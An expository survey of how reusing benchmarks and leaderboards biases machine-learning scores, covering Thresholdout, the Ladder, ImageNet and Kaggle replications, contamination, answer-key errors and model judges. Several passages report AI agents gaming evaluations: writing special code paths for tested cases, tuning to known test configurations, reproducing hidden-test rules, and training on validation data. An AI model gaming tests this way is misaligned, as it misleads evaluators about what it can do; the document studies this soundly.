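3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, the developer learns only that they agree. She can rely on the training average.
4. If they differ by more, she receives the holdout average with a little noise, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a budget. (The paper's introduction says the training average at this point, apparently by mistake.)
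5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

Suppose the developer with the 401 guessers has 10,000 public questions as well as the 10,000 hidden ones, and the threshold is about 3 points. A guesser's public and hidden scores typically differ by less than a point, so she learns almost nothing about the hidden set. If she builds a vote from the public scores, it scores 56% on the public questions and 50% on the hidden ones, so Thresholdout reports roughly 50%.

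The noise provides differential privacy, which means that replacing any one question would barely change the probabilities of the algorithm's possible outputs. A model built from those outputs therefore can't closely fit the particular questions in the holdout set. For a holdout set of n questions, the number of submissions that Thresholdout can handle grows exponentially with n, provided the developer overfits the training set no more than about n² times.

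### The Ladder

Competitions on the website Kaggle score submissions against hidden answers and rank teams by their best result. Blum and Hardt observed that such a leaderboard only needs to be right about the best model so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, handles each submission as follows.

1. Calculate its score on the hidden answers.
2. If the score beats the published best by more than a fixed step, round it to a multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
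3. Otherwise, show the old best again. The participant learns only that the submission didn't improve enough.

With a step of 1 point, the first of the 401 guessers would typically get a published score of 50%. A later one would exceed 51%, and probably none would exceed 52%. The attacker would see two scores and learn very little from the other 399 submissions, so they would have almost no information to use in the vote.

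In their proof, Blum and Hardt count the possible histories of the leaderboard. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a step of η the best score can improve at most about 1/η times. A record of which submissions improved the best score, and to what value, describes the whole history. There are few enough possible records that the usual error bounds hold for all of them at once. With a well-chosen step, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n questions.

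For a fixed accuracy, the test set therefore only has to grow as log k. If the leaderboard publishes every score to high precision, the majority-vote attack produces an error of order √(k/n), so n has to grow in proportion to k. Adding suitable noise to every score reduces the required growth to √k. Going from 100 submissions to a million would multiply the number of questions needed by 3 with the Ladder, by 100 with noisy scores and by 10,000 with exact scores.

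These are growth rates, and the actual guarantee is weak for moderately sized test sets. For 401 submissions and 10,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the error is within about 16 points, with 95% probability, even with the best choice of step. The Ladder did much better in tests. When attacked on a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, a version that sets its own step showed only a small bias, no larger than the best of k random guessers would produce by luck. Blum and Hardt also recomputed the rankings of a Kaggle competition from 1,785 submissions, and only a few places among the top ten changed.

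If the leaderboard runs a separate Ladder for each team, the guarantee assumes that each team has only one account. A participant with M accounts can collect feedback from M Ladders, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set may then have to grow roughly in proportion to M. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each rank, an approach that doesn't depend on who made the submission.

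Blum and Hardt think the Ladder may also explain why heavily reused test sets sometimes show little overfitting. If developers respond only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

### More than one way to be best

That explanation assumes a single ranking, but many language-model benchmarks publish separate scores for several tasks, and users care about different tasks. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi showed how this weakens the Ladder's protection.

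Take an example from their paper with two criteria, on which three models arrive in turn.

| Model | Errors on criterion 1 | Errors on criterion 2 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A leaderboard that ranks models by the equal-weight average publishes the first two results and withholds the third. A user who cares only about criterion 2 would rank the third model first by 30 points, so a leaderboard that also serves this user has to publish the third result. A single ranking with a step of 10 points allows only about ten improvements. If users can weight d criteria however they like, the number of models that become best under some weighting can grow exponentially with d.

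The theorem concerns the smallest test set that can reliably track the best score under every weighting while k models arrive, each possibly built in response to earlier feedback. At a fixed, sufficiently small error and risk of failure:

- for any fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows as log k;
- once the number of criteria reaches a constant times log k, it grows as √k.

The second rate is the same as the rate for giving accurate answers about every submission, so tracking only the best no longer helps. The proof gives each submission a pattern of strengths that makes it best under some weighting. The leaderboard then has to reveal something about every submission, which the Ladder was meant to prevent. Reporting only the name of the approximate winner doesn't help, because the attacker can recover a score from a series of comparisons. Limiting the weightings does help. If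 users can rank models on only one criterion at a time, the √k rate doesn't apply until the number of criteria is of the same order as k.

The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so it can't show whether five or ten criteria are enough to cause trouble. Allouah and Duchi tested this by attacking saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their attack resembles the one with random guessers. Each submission is a random rule that assigns each question to one of two real models, and the final submission follows a majority vote of the rules that did well. They split each benchmark into a reused part, which supplied the feedback, and a held-out part.

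The attacker received one of two kinds of feedback. Under the first, the leaderboard showed a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Under the second, it showed only new records in the overall score. The score gap is the largest difference during an attack, in percentage points, between the best published score and the best score on the held-out part. The table gives the value that 90% of attacks did not exceed. A false winner beats all the real models on the reused part but not on the held-out part.

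| Benchmark | Gap, task scores | Gap, overall records | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Each figure comes from 250 attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others. No final submission ranked first on the held-out part.

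Some of each gap is presumably due to chance differences between the two parts, so the difference between the columns is better evidence than any single figure. This leaderboard published every new record, however small the improvement, so the last column doesn't show a failure of the Ladder. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8.4% with overall records but only to 66.8% with task scores.

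They conclude only that a vulnerability exists. The experiments don't show how often it affects ordinary model development, and few developers would submit tens of thousands of random rules. But the results weaken one argument for trusting reused benchmarks, because past experience with single-score leaderboards, including the replication studies, may not apply to benchmarks that publish many scores.

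### Can a Bayesian ignore selection?

The bias in the best of 20 scores is an average over the test sets that the developer might have drawn. A Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle doesn't use such averages, so she may seem able to ignore selection, just as she can ignore stopping rules. Dawid made this argument in 1994. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's* (Senn, 2008) quotes his reason, that Bayesian posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data". Once she has conditioned on all 20 scores, knowing that she is looking at the highest one gives her no further information.

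She still doesn't take the highest score as the true accuracy. Suppose she knows that the true accuracies of such variants are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is about as large as the standard error, so she gives the prior and the data roughly equal weight, and from a score of 74% she estimates a true accuracy of about 72%. Her estimate is the same whether the developer tested one variant or 20. The prior already describes how variants differ, so the other 19 scores add no information about this one.

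In practice, she doesn't know the spread beforehand and has to learn it from the scores. Senn handles this with a hierarchical prior, in which the variants share an unknown feature such as their average, so the other scores affect the estimate for the best one. If all 20 scores are spread by about 2 points, chance alone could explain the differences, and a reasonable hierarchical model moves the estimate for the best variant most of the way back to 70%. This corrects for the winner's curse without a separate term for selection.

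A poor prior does not provide this protection. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, and selected the 932 with the most striking measurements. With the correct prior, the 95% credible intervals covered 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a separate flat prior for each quantity, the intervals covered 95.1% of all 100,000 but only 65.4% of the selected ones. *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference* (2023) shows that the large-sample agreement between Bayesian and frequentist intervals that Arawjo relies on does not hold under selection.

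The argument so far also assumes that the Bayesian sees all the results. If the developer publishes only the best score, a reader can't use the other 19 to learn the spread. The reader knows only that the best of some number of scores was 74%, so the likelihood has to be the probability of that fact. If the variants are near-copies with the same unknown accuracy, the likelihood is highest at an accuracy of 74% for one variant, about 70% for the best of 20 and less than 68% for the best of 1,000. A reader who doesn't know the number of variants can't choose between these estimates without a prior for that number.

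Mandel and Rinott (2007), in *On statistical inference under selection bias*, show that the effect of selection can depend on whether experiments share a success rate. In their example, a scientist runs 20-trial experiments until one has at most one success, then consults a statistician. The statistician sees one success and uses a uniform prior for the success rate. If each experiment has its own rate, drawn from that prior, the 95% credible interval is 1.2% to 23.8%, the same as without selection. If all the experiments share one rate, the interval is 6.2% to 97.8%, because the scientist would eventually have found such a result at almost any rate.

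The likelihood principle requires the second interval. When the experiments share one rate, the chance that a result reaches the statistician depends on that unknown rate, which changes the shape of the likelihood function. If each experiment has its own rate, that chance averages out to a constant and the selection can be ignored. A reader who actually knew how the accuracies of a developer's variants were distributed would therefore only need to shrink the published winner's score towards the prior as usual, with no further correction for selection.

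The blog post *My likelihood depends on your frequency properties* (2014) makes the point with two scientists. Alice has all her data, so she can ignore her rule for what to publish when she computes her likelihood. Bob reads only her papers, so his likelihood depends on how often her rule would report strong evidence when there is no effect, which is a frequentist error rate. If she reports effects only when the evidence is strong and he takes her published likelihood ratios at face value, he will end up believing in all of those effects.

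Some Bayesians would adjust for selection even with complete data. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, proposes basing the posterior on the joint distribution of data and parameters, conditional on the data having passed the selection. The inference then applies only to settings with that kind of selection. The case for this adjustment is weaker for someone who has seen all 20 scores and has a good joint prior, because the hierarchical model already lowers the estimate of the winner's score.

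When a test set is reused adaptively, the joint prior must also describe how each new model depends on earlier scores. A Bayesian who knows that the majority vote came from 401 random guessers will predict 50% accuracy on new questions, whatever the vote scored on the test. If she knows only that it got about 5,600 of 10,000 questions right, and treats those questions as a fresh sample, her 95% credible interval will be about 55% to 57%.

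## How much overfitting reused test sets have shown

The majority vote of 401 random guessers scores 56% on a reused test and 50% on new questions, but nobody builds models that way. To measure how much ordinary development overfits a test set, researchers have tested existing models on new questions and compared the scores with the old ones. The new scores are often lower, but reuse of the old test set is only one possible reason.

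### Three causes of a lower score

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) split the fall from an old test set to a new one into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score)

Here A is the model's accuracy on the population the old questions were drawn from, and A′ is its accuracy on the population the new ones were drawn from. The first bracket includes adaptive overfitting and any gain from training on leaked test questions. The middle bracket is the effect of a change in the difficulty or kind of question. The last bracket is chance error from drawing the new questions, which shrinks as the new set grows. We can't separate these causes using only one model's two scores, but we can with other observations.

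| Cause | What an evaluator should see |
|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Models tuned longest on the old scores fall most. They also fall on a random half of the old test set whose scores nobody saw during development. |
| Harder or different questions | Every model falls, however little anyone tuned it. Changing the rule for selecting new questions changes the size of the fall. |
| Leaked test questions | The fall depends on each model's training data and tends to be larger for older questions. A model may write out test questions that nobody showed it. |

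The hidden random half is the cleanest check for adaptive overfitting because both halves come from the same population. It doesn't detect a leak that covers both halves, since that would inflate the model's scores on both.

### The rebuilt image tests

CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had been competing on both for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues built new test sets from the original image sources, following the original selection procedures as closely as they could. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The new sets were large enough that chance could explain only a point or two of the drop.

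The classifiers' ranking hardly changed on the new tests. Classifiers with higher old scores also tended to lose less, especially on CIFAR-10, where each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new one. If the high scores had come from years of tuning to the old test set, the newest classifiers should have lost the most.

Part of that pattern is a ceiling effect. Recht and colleagues sketch a model similar to the Rasch model of ability and difficulty, but with the normal curve in place of log-odds. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier's score falls by the same number of standard deviations, which is many percentage points in the middle of the range and few near 100%. The last column of the table shows this conversion for some of their results.

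| Test set | Classifier | Old score | New score | Fall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 0.45 |
| ImageNet | Best tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 0.32 |

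On CIFAR-10 the drop is nearly constant, as it would be if the images were harder. On ImageNet the best classifier dropped slightly more than the old ones. The difference amounts to about 1.5 points, so a little adaptive overfitting is possible, though the simple model may just fit imperfectly.

More direct evidence that the new images were harder comes from three versions of the new ImageNet set. All three drew correctly labelled images from the same pool, but they differed in how reliably paid workers had recognised the class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old score on the version whose images workers recognised about as reliably as the originals, 3.2 points below on a version they recognised more reliably, and 2.1 points above on the one they recognised most reliably. Changing only the selection rule can therefore move average accuracy by about 14 points.

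Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have raised every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would leave their ranking unchanged. To rule that out, they would have needed a hidden part of the original test set, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle divides each competition's test set, usually at random, into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission, but the private scores stay secret until the competition ends. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019).

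Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was within 2 points in all but five, and it was negative about as often as positive. Of those five, one had a non-random split, and three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, so its effective size was also small.

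A stricter test did find signs of overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split of its mistakes would produce a gap as large as the one observed. In the four most popular competitions, large gaps were generally more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first attempts, which is the order adaptive overfitting would produce. But the gaps were only about a point, even with up to 35,000 submissions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

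Small gaps can still change the winner. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a Kaggle entrant reports that his best private score, 0.860, came from a submission with a public score of 0.844. A reference entry he tested scored higher in public (0.856) but lower in private (0.832).

### Why reuse did so little damage

The size of the test sets is part of the explanation. ImageNet researchers usually report accuracy on 50,000 images. With that many images, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 75.6% of the time has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. Someone who tested 1,000 unrelated classifiers of that accuracy and published the best score would overstate the classifier's true accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

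Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, which further reduces the bias of the best score, as it did for the developer's 20 variants. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the classifiers' average accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the bias from 0.6 points to 0.4 points.

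Mania and colleagues also calculated how many classifiers researchers could test on ImageNet and still be 95% confident that every score is within one percentage point of the classifier's true accuracy. The standard calculation gives about 257,000, and accounting for similarity between the classifiers' predictions gives about four times as many. Both figures assume that nobody designs a classifier in response to earlier scores. If researchers do, similarity still helps in theory, but the predictions must agree much more closely for the guarantee to hold.

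Other possible explanations are that researchers respond to scores using something like the Ladder's rule, that they forget most earlier results, and that standard training methods produce too narrow a range of classifiers to exploit a particular test set. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one explanation over another, and several are probably true at once.

### Tuning on the test set deliberately

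All this evidence comes from comparisons after the fact, but Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the experiment directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training. Textbooks say to choose them on a separate validation set, but developers often use the data on which they report results. For instance, the official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps whichever version of the model scores best on the images that papers usually use to report results.

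Fregonara and colleagues used eight model architectures on each of five small benchmarks. They repeated the following procedure 30 times for every architecture, training 36,000 models in all.

1. Draw new training, validation and test sets from the benchmark's data.
2. Train 30 models with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
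4. Subtract the first model's test score from the second's. The result is the gain from tuning on the test set.

The table shows the range across the eight architectures, in percentage points, for three of the benchmarks. MNIST-1D is a simplified digit-recognition task, and in MRPC the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing.

| Benchmark | Average gain | Standard deviation between repetitions | Repetitions with no gain |
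|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.8 to 2.5 | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 48% |
| MRPC | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 13% |

The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but usually smaller than the variation between repetitions. It was often exactly zero because the same model scored best on both sets. On a separate set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, the models chosen on the two sets did about equally well, so the gain did not carry over to new data.

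The rankings barely changed because every architecture gained about the same amount. On CIFAR-10 the gains differed by at most 0.1 points, while the architectures' accuracies spanned 3 points. The ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places.

Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they say so openly. Their results support this only if everyone does it. On MRPC, RoBERTa scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, and the top-ranked DeBERTa scored 86.2% when tuned on validation data, so RoBERTa would have ranked above DeBERTa if only its developer had tuned on the test set. The comparison with run-to-run variation also offers limited reassurance, because averaging over more runs reduces random variation but not the bias, which is always in the same direction. Random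 search is also a mild form of reuse, because it doesn't use one result to choose the next trial.

### Agents that search by themselves

AI agents do use one result to choose the next trial, and two 2026 studies of them reached rather different conclusions.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (June 2026), Bertran, Roth and Wu had agents based on Claude Opus develop models on eight datasets, from census tables to language modelling. Up to several hundred times, an agent changed its training code, trained a model and received a score on validation examples it couldn't see. Scores on a third set, hidden from the agent, stayed close to the validation scores throughout.

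Bertran and colleagues think this happens because good strategies can be described briefly. They had another agent summarise each improved model's strategy in 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then gave the summary and the training data to a fresh agent. It matched the original's validation score in 38 of 41 cases. Arora and Zhang's limit for models with short descriptions then applies to the fresh agent's model. In a separate experiment, the searching agent was told only whether each model beat the previous best, and it did at least as well on all eight datasets.

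The result of 38 matches out of 41 is less precise than it appears, because a match only meant coming within 5% of the original score. At 90% accuracy that is 4.5 points, which is larger than most of the overfitting found in earlier studies. The formal guarantee for 32 tokens is also weak, since it allows an error of about 20 points with 5,000 examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The hidden third set is better evidence. In the experiment with yes-or-no feedback, its scores on five classification tasks differed from the validation scores by at most 1.9 points.

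The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one. Fresh agents given a 128-token summary failed to reproduce any of the 38. But the original agents often got these results by training on the validation examples, which is closer to a leak than to learning from scores.

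In August, *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) reported failures without any such instruction. Three language models tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, on 22 tasks. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model proposed a new version, and the search kept it if it ran faster on a few known configurations (settings such as input size), typically three. Gallego then measured the winner on a configuration the search had not used.

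The searches produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the known configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) did not show a comparable gain on the new configuration. Nine were tuned to the known configurations, three relied on patterns in the test data, and two gave wrong answers on the new configuration. The other two were harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement on the new configuration. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special code path for problems of degree 2, the only degree in the tests. The program became 8.1 times faster on those problems and 10% slower on problems of degree 3.

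The 30% also leaves out some failures. Three task descriptions revealed the final configuration by mistake, and four winning programs, which Gallego counted as successes, contained code written specially for it. When he removed the disclosure and repeated those searches, the special code disappeared. One search had originally produced a program 2.3 times faster on the final configuration, but the repeat produced one that was slower than the starting program.

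The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples, hid them from the agent, and checked the result on more examples of the same kind. Gallego used a handful of configurations, let the programs read which configuration they were running on, and checked the result on a deliberately different configuration. The failures he found therefore reflect both adaptive search and a change of distribution, although the task descriptions did specify that the code should work generally. He also ran each search only once, on one type of chip, so the 30% is a rough figure.

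Gallego also proves that when programs can recognise individual test cases, yes-or-no feedback is enough to inflate a score at about the worst-case rate. The proof is checked in Lean, apart from two standard inequalities that it assumes. Given this result, the danger for an agent benchmark depends less on whether anyone intends to cheat than on how many cases it has and whether a solution can tell them apart.

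### Old and fresh questions for language models

A further problem with language models is that the test questions may be in the training data. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on old mathematics problems and on new versions of them. A language model turned each problem into a program that changes details such as the numbers and works out the new answer. GSM8K's school problems are easier than the AIME contest's, and Beyond-AIME is a hard set that few people use.

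| Problems | Original | New versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.9% | 95.2% | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.3% | 57.3% | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.2% | 72.1% | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.5% | 70.3% | −14.2 |

Scores fell clearly only on problems that were both hard and widely circulated, and they fell twice as far on the older contest. Scores on Beyond-AIME, which was rewritten in the same way, didn't clearly fall, so rewriting doesn't generally make hard problems harder. This is the best recent evidence that familiarity with particular questions raises scores. That familiarity could come from leaked training data or from years of tuning on a popular contest, and the AIME originals may also have had unusually convenient numbers.

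The error bars also depend on what Cheng and colleagues held fixed. Their 95% interval for the AIME 2024 fall, 11.4 to 17.0 points, treats the models as a sample and the 30 problems as fixed. All 16 models' scores fell, but the models answered the same problems, so a few unlucky rewrites would have lowered every score. If the change varied between problems with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for each year would be 4.6 points. The 14-point fall would still be statistically significant, but the 7-point difference between the years would not. Rewrites by two other language models gave the same pattern, though they started from the same 60 problems.

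The order of the models held up only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.81 on AIME 2024. GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that merely paraphrasing questions changed accuracy but largely preserved the order. But a model that has memorised an answer may still get the paraphrased question right, because the answer stays the same.

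In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks directly. They gave four base models (language models before the training that turns them into assistants) a test question from each of 20 benchmarks and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval's programming problems with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake. DeepSeek's model reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval.

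Qin and colleagues then rescored the models, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but the new ranking is open to question because ERNIE would have solved some of those questions anyway. If all four models could have solved two thirds of their leaked questions unaided, ERNIE would still be narrowly first. On the other hand, the method misses leaks that a model doesn't repeat word for word.

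Agents show similar signs of overfitting. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Qin and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. On one task, the output listed the exact vocal ranges that the tests required for a piece of choral music, although the instructions gave none. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the rates are approximate. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score also fell from 83.8% to 68.0% on 89 programming tasks when their requirements or starting code changed, but those changes may have made the tasks harder.

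### Publishing only the best variant

Fresh questions don't prevent selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, users write their own questions and vote for the better of two models' answers, so the questions keep changing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the site let a few companies test several variants of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, and a model with a lead that size is expected to win about 64% of votes against the lower-scored model.

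Most of that gain probably comes from real differences in how much voters like the variants. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, a score has a standard error of about 11 points, so luck would raise the top score among ten identical models by only about 17 points. A company that releases its best variant can fairly claim the part of the gain that comes from real differences, although rivals without private testing don't get the same chance. Experiments on the real site also showed an advantage from submitting several identical or nearly identical models, and for identical models the whole advantage is luck.

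### From image classifiers to agents

The evidence supports trusting rankings more than absolute scores, provided that the developers had similar access to the test and none trained on its questions. The bias from reusing the test set is then roughly equal for everyone and cancels in comparisons. It doesn't cancel if one developer tunes on the test set, trains on leaked answers or submits ten private variants. Absolute scores are unreliable even without misconduct, since careful attempts to rebuild two image benchmarks changed them by up to 15 points.

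The experience with image classifiers applies only partly to agents. Agent benchmarks often have about a hundred tasks, and a developer can have an agent try thousands of variations overnight. Suppose she tests 1,000 variations on 100 tasks, and every variation has a true accuracy of 70%. If the correlation between the variations' results is 0.7, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. The same calculation for 50,000 ImageNet images gave less than half a point, and neither figure includes what an agent could gain by learning from its earlier scores.

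The study by Bertran and colleagues is reassuring about long searches on thousands of hidden examples, but it doesn't cover thousands of attempts on a hundred recognisable tasks. Benchmark makers could measure the bias in that case by keeping a random half of the tasks private, as Kaggle does, though with so few tasks each half would give only a rough estimate.

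## How much certainty a headline score supports

A test made of unpublished questions avoids most of the problems with reuse, but readers can still conclude more from its score than it supports. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, nobody had published. A world expert working without AI could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. It received no human hints but could search the web and write programs, and it cost less than $3 per problem on average.

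### Forty-nine out of fifty

The model attempted each of the 50 problems once and solved 49. The 98% score needs no interval if it only describes that run, but other interpretations require one.

| Reading | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Score on this run | None needed |
| Population accuracy, central-limit formula | 94.1% to 101.9% |
| Population accuracy, Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| Population accuracy, Bayesian with a uniform prior | 89.6% to 99.5% |

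The central-limit interval extends above 100%, and its lower end is also too high. A model with a true accuracy of 94%, just below the interval, would still get 49 or more right about 19% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals avoid this problem and nearly agree, as they did on Bowyer and colleagues' small benchmarks.

Under the uniform prior, Astra has about a 96% chance of solving the next problem of this kind. On a second set of 50 problems, it would score 49 or better only about half the time, and 46 or worse about one time in six.

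The Wilson interval should also be wide enough for accuracy on the fixed benchmark, though a narrower interval for that accuracy would require more runs. If Astra solved the same 49 problems in each of ten runs, its accuracy on these 50 would be very close to 98%, but the interval for other problems would stay about the same.

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, solved 46 of the 50. Astra solved all of those and three more. If the two models were equally good, all three problems would favour the same model a quarter of the time, which is far too often to conclude that Astra is better at such problems. Opus also failed one of the three because it repeatedly hit its output limit. Without web search, Astra's score fell from 49 to 46. It lost three problems and gained none, which is again too small a difference to establish that searching helped. Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved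 34, is unlikely to be luck. If those two were equally good, all fifteen problems that separate them would favour the same model only about once in 16,000 tries.

### From these problems to others

The 50 problems are not a random sample. The organisers invited experts they knew and asked for the hardest problems the experts could devise, with unpublished answers that were easy to check and difficult to guess. They advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them. Many contributors changed the parameters of a problem from one of their own recent papers. The organisers kept problems that AI could already solve, which avoids the distortion caused by filtering against earlier models.

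The Wilson interval can therefore apply, at best, to hard but fairly routine calculations of the sort such experts would submit. Even that assumes that other experts' problems would resemble these and that no solutions leaked. Chandra and colleagues can't rule out a leak, because some contributors used AI tools to work out their answers.

The mix of fields hardly affects the overall score. There are seven problems in quantum field theory and only two in particle physics, but weighting all 11 fields equally would give 98.2%. The score for any single field is much less certain. Astra's only failure was among the five problems in classical physics, and the Wilson interval for a score of four out of five is 38% to 96%.

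The problems aren't all independent either. Some of those on electronic structure build on each other, and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 made an early sign error that spread through the set. This is largely why it scored lower with web search (21) than without it (26). An interval for GLM's score should treat the linked problems as a cluster. Clustering makes little difference for Astra, because it got all the linked problems right.

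### Wrong answers in the key

At first, Chandra and colleagues marked Astra wrong on several more problems. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers agreed with the corrected ones.

Suppose three problems had wrong reference answers and nobody had checked. Astra would have scored 92%, with a Wilson interval of 81.2% to 96.8%, which excludes the 98% it got with the right key. More runs wouldn't have helped, because the key would have rejected the same correct answers every time. More questions could have made the result more misleading by narrowing the interval around the wrong score. If 6% of the reference answers on a 5,000-question test are wrong, a model that solves everything will score about 94%, with a margin of error of only 0.7 points.

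Errors in the answer key matter most near the top of the scale. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions, a model that would otherwise score 70% loses about 1.4 points, a small part of its roughly 30-point shortfall. A model that would otherwise score 98% loses about 2 points, so about half of its apparent failures come from errors in the key.

The corrections may also have been one-sided. Rechecking the problems that Astra seemed to have failed could only raise its score. If Astra had given the same wrong answer as an expert, the problem would have looked solved, and there would have been less reason to recheck it. This can't have happened often by chance, since the answers were hard-to-guess numbers. But an expert who used an AI tool might have made the same mistake as the model.

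Wrong answer keys can distort other measures more than accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, counted some correct solutions as failures. Agents that were rightly confident in those solutions looked overconfident. On a subset without the known errors, almost every agent predicted its own success more accurately.

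### When a model does the grading

Chandra and colleagues rewrote their problems to have numerical answers, partly to avoid needing a language model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. Many benchmarks need such a judge, and its mistakes can change the gaps between models' scores. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would score 69.5%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, while a model with a true accuracy of 98% would score 93.3%. The measured gap would be about 24 points instead of 28, and adding more questions would not correct the error.

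The problem is worse when judges differ over which systems they favour. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgments of answers to four sets of questions, made by nine language models on a scale from 0 to 5. For N questions and J judges, the error variance of a system's score, relative to other systems with the same questions and judges, is

Q/N + P/J + E/(NJ)

Here Q is the variance due to systems suiting particular questions, P is the variance due to judges favouring particular systems, and E is the rest. Adding questions leaves P/J unchanged, just as adding tasks can't remove the variance due to scaffolds. With one judge, the smallest difference Anand could reliably detect was 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the questions. Even with unlimited questions, it would have been 0.40 to 1.09 points. The median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28 points.

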